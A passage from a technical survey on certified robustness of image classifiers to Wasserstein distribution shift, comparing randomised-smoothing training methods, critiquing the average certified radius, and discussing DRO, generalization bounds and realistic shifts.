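| Flipped at 0.75 | | | 1 (0.0075) |
| Certified shift radius at 45% | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.060 |

For a floor of 20%, the radius is quicker to calculate by adding up how far certified accuracy exceeds the floor at 0.25, 0.50 and so on, and multiplying by the step of 0.25. SmoothAdv exceeds the floor by 26, 24, 20, 18, 13, 9 and 3 points, which total 113 and give a radius of 0.283. Gaussian training totals 70 points and MACER 126, giving radii of 0.175 and 0.315.

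Gaussian training therefore beats SmoothAdv at the high floor and loses at the low one. Its win at 45% holds regardless of how the radii are rounded. SmoothAdv's radius would be only 0.015 even if every image had the upper end of its bin, and Gaussian training's is at least 0.023. When the radii are rounded down, the two curves cross at a floor of 36.5%.

MACER leads at both floors, although SmoothAdv certifies more images at a radius of 1.25 (33% against 29%) and at every larger radius in the table. A W1 adversary first flips the images that need the smallest perturbation, so MACER benefits from its leads of 14, 9 and 6 points at radii of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. SmoothAdv's leads of 4, 10 and 11 points at larger radii do not make up the difference, even at a floor of zero.

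Zhai and colleagues chose this SmoothAdv model for its ACR, so its results do not show how SmoothAdv performs in general. Sun and colleagues certified a different SmoothAdv model at the same σ, with 65.3% accuracy at radius 0 instead of 50%. Compared with the first model, its certified shift radius is more than ten times larger at the 45% floor (0.044) and slightly smaller at the 20% floor (0.273). MACER's apparent ability to widen the certified range without losing accuracy also disappears in Sun and colleagues' results. Their Gaussian baseline, trained with four noisy copies of each image, reaches 68.7% at radius 0, four points above their figure for MACER.

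### What the average certified radius rewards

Researchers commonly chose models by ACR. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomised smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Seven of them, including DRF, claimed the best results based on ACR without being better at every radius.

Their first objection, which they prove as a theorem, is that a classifier that has learned nothing can have an ACR above any chosen number. In a problem with K classes, a classifier that always answers with the most common class is right on at least 1/K of the images, and it gives the same answer for every noisy copy of those images. Only the number of copies, n, limits its certified radius on them, which is σΦ⁻¹(α^{1/n}) for an allowed error probability α. This radius, and therefore the ACR, grows without limit as n grows. The radius grows very slowly, from 3.8σ with 100,000 copies to about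 4.8σ with ten million, but changing n can change the ranking of models even when n is small. In the earlier example, the constant classifier has a higher ACR than its rival with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), a lower one with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and a higher one again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

The second objection is about which images are worth improving. At σ = 1, raising an image's share of correct copies from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. This adds as much to ACR as raising another image's share from 0% to 76%. At a floor of 50%, only the second change normally enlarges the certified shift radius.

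Sun and colleagues then looked for this bias in training by measuring how strongly easy and hard images influence the network's weights. An image counts as easy if the network classifies more than half of its noisy copies correctly. In Gaussian training, the average influence of an easy image was 0.45 times that of a hard one. The ratio was 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS, the published method with the highest ACR.

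If attention to easy images explains the rise in average certified radius (ACR), then ignoring the hard ones should reproduce it. To test this, researchers made three changes to Gaussian training. Partway through, they discarded every training image whose noisy copies were too rarely classified correctly. At σ = 0.5, the threshold was 40%, which removed a fifth of the data. They sampled the remaining images in proportion to their approximate certified radius. They also adjusted each noise vector, keeping its length, until the network misclassified the noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, this method had a higher ACR than any earlier method they tested, at all three noise levels. On ImageNet, it achieved between 85% and 97% of the ACR gain that earlier methods had made over Gaussian training.

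Their CIFAR-10 figures at σ = 0.5 give these certified shift radii, again with the lower end of each bin:

| Training | Accuracy at radius 0 (%) | ACR | Shift radius, 45% floor | Shift radius, 20% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 68.7 | 0.562 | 0.033 | 0.203 |
| MACER | 64.7 | 0.680 | 0.042 | 0.274 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 0.684 | 0.044 | 0.273 |
| Consistency | 64.1 | 0.716 | 0.045 | 0.296 |
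| SmoothMix | 60.6 | 0.738 | 0.036 | 0.311 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3 | 0.757 | 0.043 | 0.327 |
| All three changes | 59.3 | 0.760 | 0.036 | 0.335 |
| Discarding and resampling only | 68.5 | 0.672 | 0.053 | 0.274 |

At a 20% accuracy floor, ranking the methods by ACR gives almost the same order as ranking them by certified radius. At 45%, ACR is hardly useful for predicting the radius, and the network with the record ACR has a smaller radius than SmoothAdv. At 60%, that network has no certified radius because its accuracy is below the floor even on unaltered images, where Gaussian training is 8.7 points above it. As on MNIST, the radius at a high floor depends on the correctly classified images with the smallest radii.

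In the last row, discarding hard images and resampling the others, without the adversarial noise, leaves accuracy on unaltered images almost unchanged and gives the largest radius in the table at 45%. So discarding hard images does not cause the loss at high floors. The network would have misclassified most of them anyway, and a W1 adversary doesn't need to alter images that are already misclassified, however badly. The images that matter are those the network gets right by a small margin, and training with adversarial noise gives up accuracy on these. Discarding hard images can still do harm. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that never learns certain difficult faces, which a certificate on average accuracy would not reveal.

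Sun and colleagues propose reporting the distribution of p_A instead of ACR, and they count one model as better than another only if it is ahead at every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1. Among the published methods at σ = 0.5, they list only one clear ordering, CAT-RS over SmoothMix. When all methods certify with the same number of noisy copies, they suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. That is less useful for distribution shift, which requires sorting the radii of a single network, because the best accuracies at different radii may come from different networks.

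No one appears to have published a rebuttal to the critique of ACR, but the later *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still treats ACR as a main quantity, alongside certified accuracy.

### Is the trade forced?

The trade is unavoidable in linear regression. Mehrabi and colleagues assume unlimited data, so the trade in the table of squared errors does not come from a small sample. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) likewise derives a limit that no amount of data or computing power can remove.

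Classification can be kinder. Mehrabi and colleagues also study two classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with linear classifiers and straight-line distance. The signed distance from an input to the decision boundary then follows a normal curve of fixed width, and tilting the boundary only moves the centre of that curve. The boundary perpendicular to μ moves it furthest, so the same classifier is best at every shift radius and there is no trade. With other distances, such as the largest change to any coordinate, the trade returns. (The paper computes those trade-off curves on the premise that the zero-one loss is convex in the classifier's weights, which it is not, so the curves may miss some of the best classifiers.)

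Classes of photographs may be far enough apart for a classifier to avoid this trade in principle. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in four data sets and found that the classes were separated. It proves that for any separated data there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and gives the same answer when an input changes by up to some size r. By the sorting certificate, such a classifier would have a certified shift radius of at least (1 − a)r at an accuracy floor a, with no loss of accuracy on the original data.

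The existence of that classifier does not mean that training can find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any training set size, there is a family of distributions on which every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%. Yet each distribution has a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple algorithm always finds a linear classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy. The proof relies on distributions constructed so that the robust rule is too complicated to infer from the sample, so it does not show that photographs have the same problem.

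Experiments with larger networks suggest that part of the trade on real images comes from limited data and capacity. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made their network four times as wide, which raised accuracy on unaltered images from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, doubling the width raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. After they added images from a diffusion model to the training set, a larger network was more accurate at every radius they reported.

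Increasing a network's capacity can lower both its ordinary and worst-case error without reducing the trade-off between them. When Mehrabi and colleagues fitted two-layer networks with random first-layer weights to a quadratic function, widening the network lowered both errors, but the gap between the best model for each remained as large as before. Current robust networks are also still less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models had between 50% and 84% accuracy on these images, while the ordinary reference model had 93.6%.

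A result from July 2026 ties capacity to a Wasserstein radius directly, though for a different task. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, where a language model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt. Their model reads N solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts one more answer. The distribution that shifts is the distribution of tasks, each a list of d coefficients, and the adversary can choose any task distribution within W2 distance ρ of the expected one. Their bound on the worst average loss is

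$$\mathcal{R}_\rho\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_0+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

where 𝓛₀ is the loss without a shift, m is the width of each attention head, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. For a fixed tolerable rise in loss they conclude that the safe radius grows as √m, so a model with heads four times as wide could withstand twice the shift.

The proof relies on strong assumptions: the model is a single layer of linear attention, the inputs, noise and tasks are Gaussian, and pretraining has reached the global optimum. At that optimum, the model performs ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) on the examples in the prompt. Neither the ridge regression formula nor the limit on the model's sensitivity that the paper derives from it contains m. The factor √(d/m) comes from a separate assumption about how sensitivity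 scales with head width. The paper reports checking its key derivations in the proof assistant Lean, which can confirm that the steps follow but cannot test that assumption. The ρ² term also does not shrink as m grows, so with a fixed number of examples, the square-root law can hold only for shifts small enough to make this term negligible.

A trade-off remains even in this model. A stronger ridge penalty makes the predictions less sensitive to a shift, but it also biases them towards the tasks that were common in pretraining, which lowers accuracy on unusual ones.

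The experiments in *Bigger Is Safer* are suggestive at best. In simulations, the safe radius grew as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. The tests on 21 real language models, with up to seven billion parameters, gave some of the examples in the prompt the wrong label and measured the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. In one model family, with eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 for the smallest model to 0.51 for the next, whose heads are twice as wide. That is a factor of 1.16, while the square-root law predicts 1.41. With four examples, the seven-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the three-billion one. The paper calls flipped labels a proxy, and for the classifiers in the earlier sections they would be a shift of infinite transport cost, outside every Wasserstein ball. These results justify testing whether capacity widens the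 certified range of image classifiers, but they are not yet evidence that it does.

### Choosing a training radius

Suppose a developer has an accuracy floor a and expects a W1 shift of size s. The requirement is a certified shift radius of at least s at that floor, and the smoothing noise usually decides whether any training method can meet it. These are the radii for CAT-RS on CIFAR-10, from the figures of Sun and colleagues:

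| Noise σ | Accuracy at radius 0 (%) | 60% floor | 45% floor | 20% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.3 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.288 |
| 0.5 | 62.3 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.327 |
| 1.0 | 43.2 | none | none | 0.194 |

The zero is a tiny positive radius rounded down. At a 45% floor, even plain Gaussian training with σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.067, larger than any method in the longer table achieves with σ = 0.5. Using σ = 0.5 is better only at the lowest floor.

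With σ fixed, the floor and the shift suggest a training radius. If the classifier has accuracy A₀ on the original data, the adversary has to flip a share A₀ − a of the images, so their average radius must be at least s/(A₀ − a). If the radii in question are spread evenly from zero, the last image to fall has twice the average:

$$r\;\approx\;\frac{2s}{A_0-a}$$

This is a reasonable first guess for SmoothAdv's attack radius or for the target radius in MACER's hinge. With A₀ = 66%, a floor of 45% and an expected shift of 0.05, the guess is 0.48. With a floor of 60%, it is 1.67, close to the largest radius that CERTIFY can return at σ = 0.5, which is a sign that the noise is too strong for that floor. The guess needs revising after training because a larger r lowers A₀, which raises the required radius.

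For DRO, where the training radius is itself a shift radius, theory supports the obvious choice. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the loss on one actual shifted distribution instead of the worst one. Let θ₀ be the best model for the original data, L a limit on the slope of the loss, and Λ_ρ(θ₀) the amount by which the worst loss of θ₀ in a W1 ball of radius ρ exceeds its ordinary loss. For a model trained at radius ρ, the loss in excess of the best possible is then at most

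$$L\cdot\max(s-\rho,\,0)\;+\;\Lambda_\rho(\theta_0)\;+\;\text{terms that do not depend on }\rho$$

The first term is the part of the shift that the ball fails to cover, and the second is the loss that comes from guarding against shifts within the ball. Since a worst-case loss cannot rise faster than L per unit of radius, enlarging ρ towards s never makes the bound worse, and enlarging it beyond s brings no benefit. The bound is therefore smallest at ρ = s. It concerns loss, not accuracy, and for a deep network L may be too large for the bound to be informative, but it is still a reason against adding a large safety margin to the radius.

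The trained model can also change abruptly as the radius ρ grows. In an example from the same paper, all the data sit at z = 1 and the loss is |1 − θz|. DRO returns θ = 1, as ordinary training does, for every radius below 1, and θ = 0 for every radius above 1. A developer who tried only radii below 1 would conclude that DRO has no effect.

Often s is unknown. *Robust satisficing* replaces the radius with a target. The developer states an acceptable loss, and the method minimises how much the loss can exceed it per unit of shift. According to bounds derived by Li and colleagues, DRO is preferable when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, and satisficing can be preferable when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a version even better suited to an accuracy floor, which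 picks the available action that meets the target under the widest range of perturbations. For classifiers, this means training several networks at different radii and noise levels, sorting each network's certified radii on a validation set, and keeping the network with the largest shift radius at the floor. The final certificate should come from separate test images, because the chosen network's lead on the validation set is partly due to chance.

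Statistical methods for choosing the radius mostly account for how far a finite sample may lie from its source distribution, rather than how far that distribution may later shift. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler, 2022) shows how to predict the error of a robust linear estimator for each radius, and so find the best radius without trial and error. However, that radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows, while a shift caused by a new camera does not. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that choosing a radius by validation or judgement does not guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution. Records of past shifts can help to estimate s, but *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which learns both quantities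 from earlier tasks, cautions that a better calibrated ball need not lead to a different decision. A more precise estimate of s is useful only if it would change which network the developer keeps.

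## Whether the guarantee carries over to new samples and real shifts

A well-chosen shift radius is useful only if the certificate applies to the data the classifier will receive in use. The sorting certificate covers alterations of one set of test images. In use, the classifier receives new images, possibly from sources too different from the original to fall within a small Wasserstein ball around it.

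### From a sample to its source

WRM's certificate extends to the source distribution only with an added error term. Training picks parameters θ that do well on the same images used to compute the bound, so the average loss on those images underestimates the loss on new images from that distribution. Sinha and colleagues correct for this by making the bound hold for every θ at once. The correction grows with the *covering number*, the smallest number of loss functions such that every loss function the network can produce is close to one of them at every input, because a larger covering number means more ways to fit a sample by luck.

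For a model with k parameters and n training examples, the error term is proportional to √(k/n). With a million parameters, 60,000 training images, a loss between 0 and 1, and the unspecified constants set to 1, the term is about 4.1, which makes the bound about four times the maximum possible loss. This is why the paper concedes that its bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

Another approach is to enlarge the ball around the sample until it contains the source. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* gives the classical W1 radius for this. For a large sample of inputs with d > 2 coordinates, it is

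$$\rho_n=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/d}$$

where β is the allowed probability of failure and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent 1/d makes this radius shrink extremely slowly. The source has probability mass in the gaps between the sample points, and that mass has to travel to the nearest point. Halving the gaps in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many points.

Photographs fill only a small part of pixel space, so d can be smaller than the number of pixels. Liu and colleagues quote estimates that images vary in about 13 directions for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR-10. Even with these smaller values of d, halving the radius would take about 8,000 times as many images for MNIST and 67 million times as many for CIFAR-10. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes this rate as essentially optimal, so a better proof would not reduce these requirements much.

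The same paper points out that the ball only has to contain some distribution on which the model does at least as badly as on the source, not the source itself. If the loss has a constant slope a, the worst average loss in a W1 ball of radius ρ is |a|ρ above the sample average. The sampling error in that average is roughly the loss's standard deviation divided by √n, so a radius proportional to 1/√n is enough for a fixed model, regardless of the number of pixels. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) reviews a method that selects a radius of this order, but the method's guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data.

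Using held-out images is simpler. If the developer fixes the network before looking at the test images, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The *Clopper–Pearson* lower limit is the accuracy at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a chosen small probability. For 9,000 correct answers out of 10,000 and a probability of 0.1%, the limit is 89.0%, regardless of the number of pixels or parameters. Kumar and colleagues' certificate starts from a limit of this kind, so it already covers distributions near the source distribution itself.

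The same method can also extend the sorting certificate to the source, so that the W1 ball is centred on the source instead of on the test images. In its dual form, the certificate averages the penalties max(0, 1 − γR) over the n test images. Because each penalty lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average over the source exceeds the test average by at most √(log(1/α)/(2n)), except with probability α. For 10,000 images and α = 0.1%, this is 1.9 percentage points if the developer picks γ in advance, or 2.4 points after trying 100 values. Allowing for errors in CERTIFY's radii adds another 0.1 points.

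The test images must be independent draws, and using them to choose between networks weakens the result slightly. If the developer compares 20 networks and keeps the best, the Clopper–Pearson limit in the example falls from 89.0% to 88.8%.

In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) bound the same gap without held-out data. They compute a region containing every set of weights that training could have reached with some of the training examples replaced, then bound how much the loss varies across that region. If replacing examples hardly changes the loss, the network's training performance cannot be due to a few lucky examples. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier computable, proven bounds, but they loosen as networks get deeper. They also limit the expected gap over all training sets, not the gap for the particular network the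 developer has trained. With φ_γ in place of the ordinary loss, the method could in principle replace WRM's covering-number term, but the paper does not cover shifted distributions. For a developer who can hold out 10,000 labelled images, the binomial limit is simpler and applies to the actual network.

### Robust overfitting

Accuracy under attack on held-out images can also fall late in training, which is called robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues found this both in standard adversarial training and in UDR, a 2022 method that trains against a Wasserstein ball with a learned dual variable.

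To allow for the difference between the training sample and its source, their remedy adds a KL budget ν to the Wasserstein ball. (They write γ for ν and ε for ρ.) With P̂ as the training sample, the ambiguity set is

$$\{\,Q:\ \text{some } Q' \text{ satisfies } W_p(\hat P,Q')\le\rho \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{KL}(Q',Q)\le\nu\,\}$$

The algorithm uses gradient steps to alter the images in each batch, updates the dual variable, and gives more weight to the altered images with the highest losses, within the KL budget. It then updates the network on the weighted batch.

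By their theorem, the worst loss in this set is an upper limit on the average loss on the source, for all parameters at once, with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\nu n}\left(\frac{4}{\delta}\right)^{m}$$

For p = 1, δ = ρ / (1 + D), where D is the largest distance between any two inputs, and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible inputs. The version of the guarantee for new images under attack requires a training radius somewhat larger than the attack radius.

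The theorem gives no guarantee at the settings Liu and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 experiments, which were 50,000 images, ν = 0.1 and a radius of 8/255, with distance measured by the largest change to any pixel. The probability in the theorem is positive only if m, the number of balls needed to cover all possible images, is below about 900. Every possible image would then have to lie within four intensity levels, at every pixel, of one of 900 images. Liu and colleagues argue that the low intrinsic dimension of images makes this condition practical, but in 26 dimensions, even two balls per dimension would mean about 67 million in total.

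The algorithm also minimises a smaller quantity than the one in the theorem. The KL condition lets Q put mass on inputs where Q′ has none, so with ν = 0.1 the adversary may place 9.5% of the mass on any input. The algorithm, however, only reweights the altered training images.

The experiments are therefore the better evidence for the method. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 test images for an 18-layer residual network trained for 200 passes through the data. "Best" and "final" are accuracies under a ten-step gradient attack, measured at the best point in training and at the end. HR is an earlier method that combines a KL budget with a different distance.

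| Training | Unaltered | Best | Final | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 84.8 | 52.9 | 45.2 | 41.6 |
| UDR | 83.9 | 53.2 | 46.6 | 42.8 |
| HR | 84.0 | 51.2 | 47.3 | 42.0 |
| Wasserstein and KL | 83.3 | 52.0 | 48.6 | 44.1 |

The new method reduces the decline from 6.6 points for UDR to 3.4 and gives the highest final accuracy. But UDR's best accuracy is higher, so a developer who stops training at the right time may not need the new method. The pattern is the same for a larger network, where UDR falls from 55.8% to 49.0% and the new method from 53.9% to 51.3%. Raising ν to 0.2 reduces overfitting further but lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 80.4%. All these attacks limit the change to each image separately, so they do not test robustness to shifts within a W1 ball, and none resembles a natural shift.

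### When the same input has a different label

The infinite cost of changing labels leaves out an important kind of shift, in which the relation between records and labels changes. Suppose people with identical census records are more likely to earn over $50,000 in one state than in another. If the overall share of high earners also differs, the distance between the two states is infinite, as it was for the two hospitals. If the share is the same, a moving plan can connect the two, but only by moving high earners' records to where low earners' records were, and vice versa. The distance may be very large even if both states have the same mix of records.

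*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates this *label-relation shift* from covariate shift. The method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then uses the classifier's probabilities to reweight both data sets towards the inputs they share. On these shared inputs, any difference in the model's error between the old and new data must come from the labels. The rest of the performance drop comes from the change in inputs.

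Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied robust overfitting, applied this method to US census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They found 169 pairs of data sets between which accuracy dropped by more than eight points. Label-relation shift was the main cause in at least 80% of these pairs. In one case, a model that predicted income with 81.7% accuracy in California had 71.4% accuracy in Puerto Rico, and label-relation shift accounted for 89% of the drop. The model had no information about language, which affects income differently in Puerto Rico. Adding a feature for English reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1 without robust training.

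The same study notes that this kind of shift should be rarer for photographs, because people usually label a picture by looking at it. The census results are therefore a stronger objection to Wasserstein certificates for tabular data than to those for the image classifiers discussed so far.

### DRO on natural shifts

DRO has mostly given disappointing results on natural shifts. Namkoong, one of WRM's inventors, presented an analysis of 10,000 DRO models on census tasks in the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. The type of model mattered far more than the ambiguity set, and tree ensembles did better than linear models and neural networks. The effect of the ambiguity set varied from task to task. DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state, which is close to what it optimises.

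*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found almost no difference between methods. When predicting sepsis on shifted data, DRO and an ordinary neural network both had 92.5% accuracy, and LightGBM, a tree ensemble, had 92.8%. These comparisons are better evidence about DRO in general than about the methods in the earlier sections, because they are not specific to Wasserstein balls.

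Wasserstein DRO itself did better in one test, but the shifts were synthetic. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), the test loss without shift was 1.09 for ordinary training and 0.97 for Wasserstein DRO. With a shift probability of 0.25, the losses were 1.29 and 1.22. DRO's relative advantage fell from about 10% to 5% as the shift became more frequent, so much of it may come from better learning on a finite sample rather than protection against shift.

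*Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical gains from DRO on images as limited. Research on domain generalization trains models on some kinds of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and tests them on others, such as sketches. Namkoong reaches a similar conclusion from ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet on which classifiers lose considerable accuracy. Namkoong reports that larger training sets have closed some of that gap, while changes to the training algorithm have not.

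Inflexible tools may be part of the problem. *DRO* (2025), which introduces a software library with 79 combinations of methods, gives them as one reason for DRO's limited success in applications. None of this work includes the most relevant experiment, which would measure how far some naturally shifted data lie from the original data and compare a classifier's accuracy on the shifted data with its certified accuracy curve.

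### The wrong distance

For images, that experiment would probably fail at the second step if it used pixel distance. Suppose a new camera makes every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image brighter by 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 intensity levels. Nobody would notice the change, but each image has 3,072 values, so it moves a distance of 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.55. No moving plan can give a shorter distance, because the average image also moves by 0.55. This exceeds every certified shift radius calculated above for CIFAR-10, even at an accuracy floor of 20%. The certificates therefore can't guarantee even 20% accuracy on the new camera's images, though a classifier would almost certainly still work well on them.

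A W1 ball with a radius of only 0.1 includes distributions in which 1% of the images have moved by 10, enough to turn 100 of an image's 3,072 values from black to white. A ball based on pixel distance therefore includes strange shifts while leaving out some harmless ones.

Critics of DRO often object that it guards against distributions that would never occur. In Namkoong's example, KL-DRO reweighted California's records into a worst case unlike the real states. Tree ensembles trained on that worst case did better in the worst of the 50 states, but their accuracy over all the states dropped a lot. A Wasserstein adversary has more freedom because it can also create new records.

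A certificate is still valid when the worst case is implausible, because it bounds accuracy from below for every distribution in the ball, including the plausible ones. But the bound is then lower than it needs to be, and training gives up accuracy to resist shifts that will not happen.

Cheng and colleagues mention a more radical objection, a proof that DRO for classification returns the best classifier for the original data. Le and colleagues describe such a result, but for sets defined by f-divergences, the family that includes KL. The result does not hold for Wasserstein balls in general. In the four-point example, moving the threshold to −1 improves the worst case even if it misclassifies a few negative inputs in the original data.

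### Smaller and more realistic sets

One answer to the charge of implausibility is to change the transport cost. Sinha and colleagues note that making it infinite outside a small region of an image confines the adversary to that region. Kumar and colleagues' colour cost similarly confines the adversary, but to a type of transformation rather than a region. On census data, Namkoong tested methods including Wasserstein DRO with the adversary allowed to change only the features that had shifted most between age groups. Performance varied greatly with the choice of features, so the restriction helps only if the developer chooses them well.

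Cheng and colleagues let the adversary change an image's style by adjusting the mean and variance of each channel in the network's internal representation, within a Wasserstein ball. Training then aligns the original and restyled versions. They report better results than earlier methods on five benchmarks. Their system also uses language prompts and combines predictions at test time, so the overall result does not show how much the Wasserstein component contributes.

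Other methods learn the ambiguity set from data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) and *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) build it with generative models, so that the worst case still looks like real data. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) keeps the Wasserstein penalty but treats the adversary as a generator of "adverse but plausible outcomes" that developers can inspect. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that the worst-case loss can be infinite if an adversary may replace even a small fraction of the data with anything. It learns a region that contains most of the data and uses that region to keep the worst-case loss finite.

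A guarantee over a learned set depends on the model that defines the set. If a generator was trained only on images from old cameras, its set may not contain images from a new one, in which case the certificate does not cover them. A pixel ball is crude, but anyone can check whether a given change to an image lies inside it.

### Estimating the distance to new data

Whichever transport cost the developer chooses, the certificate is useful only if the new data lie within the certified shift radius. The new data often have no labels, and comparing only the inputs can underestimate the distance. Every transport plan that preserves labels is also a valid plan for the inputs alone, so the distance between inputs is never larger than the one in the certificate, but it can be much smaller. Sampling raises the estimate, because even two samples from the same source are some distance apart. If images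 vary in 26 directions, ten times as much data reduces that distance by only about 8%. Without labels, it is therefore hard to know whether the estimate is too low or too high.

Paired data would avoid both problems. If the developer photographs the same objects with the old and new cameras, each pair shows where one image has moved, and its label stays the same. The pairs form a complete moving plan, though perhaps not the one that moves images the least, so the average distance between paired images is an upper limit on the W1 distance. The developer can estimate that average from n pairs with an error that shrinks as 1/√n.

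A developer who has labelled data from the new source can assess accuracy there without a Wasserstein ball. In the census study, Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled sample from the target "goes a long way". If a classifier gets 200 of 250 new examples right, the Clopper–Pearson limit puts its accuracy on that source at 75% or higher, with 95% confidence, whatever kind of shift occurred. A distributional certificate is more useful before such a sample exists, when the developer has to rely on a transport cost and radius chosen in advance.
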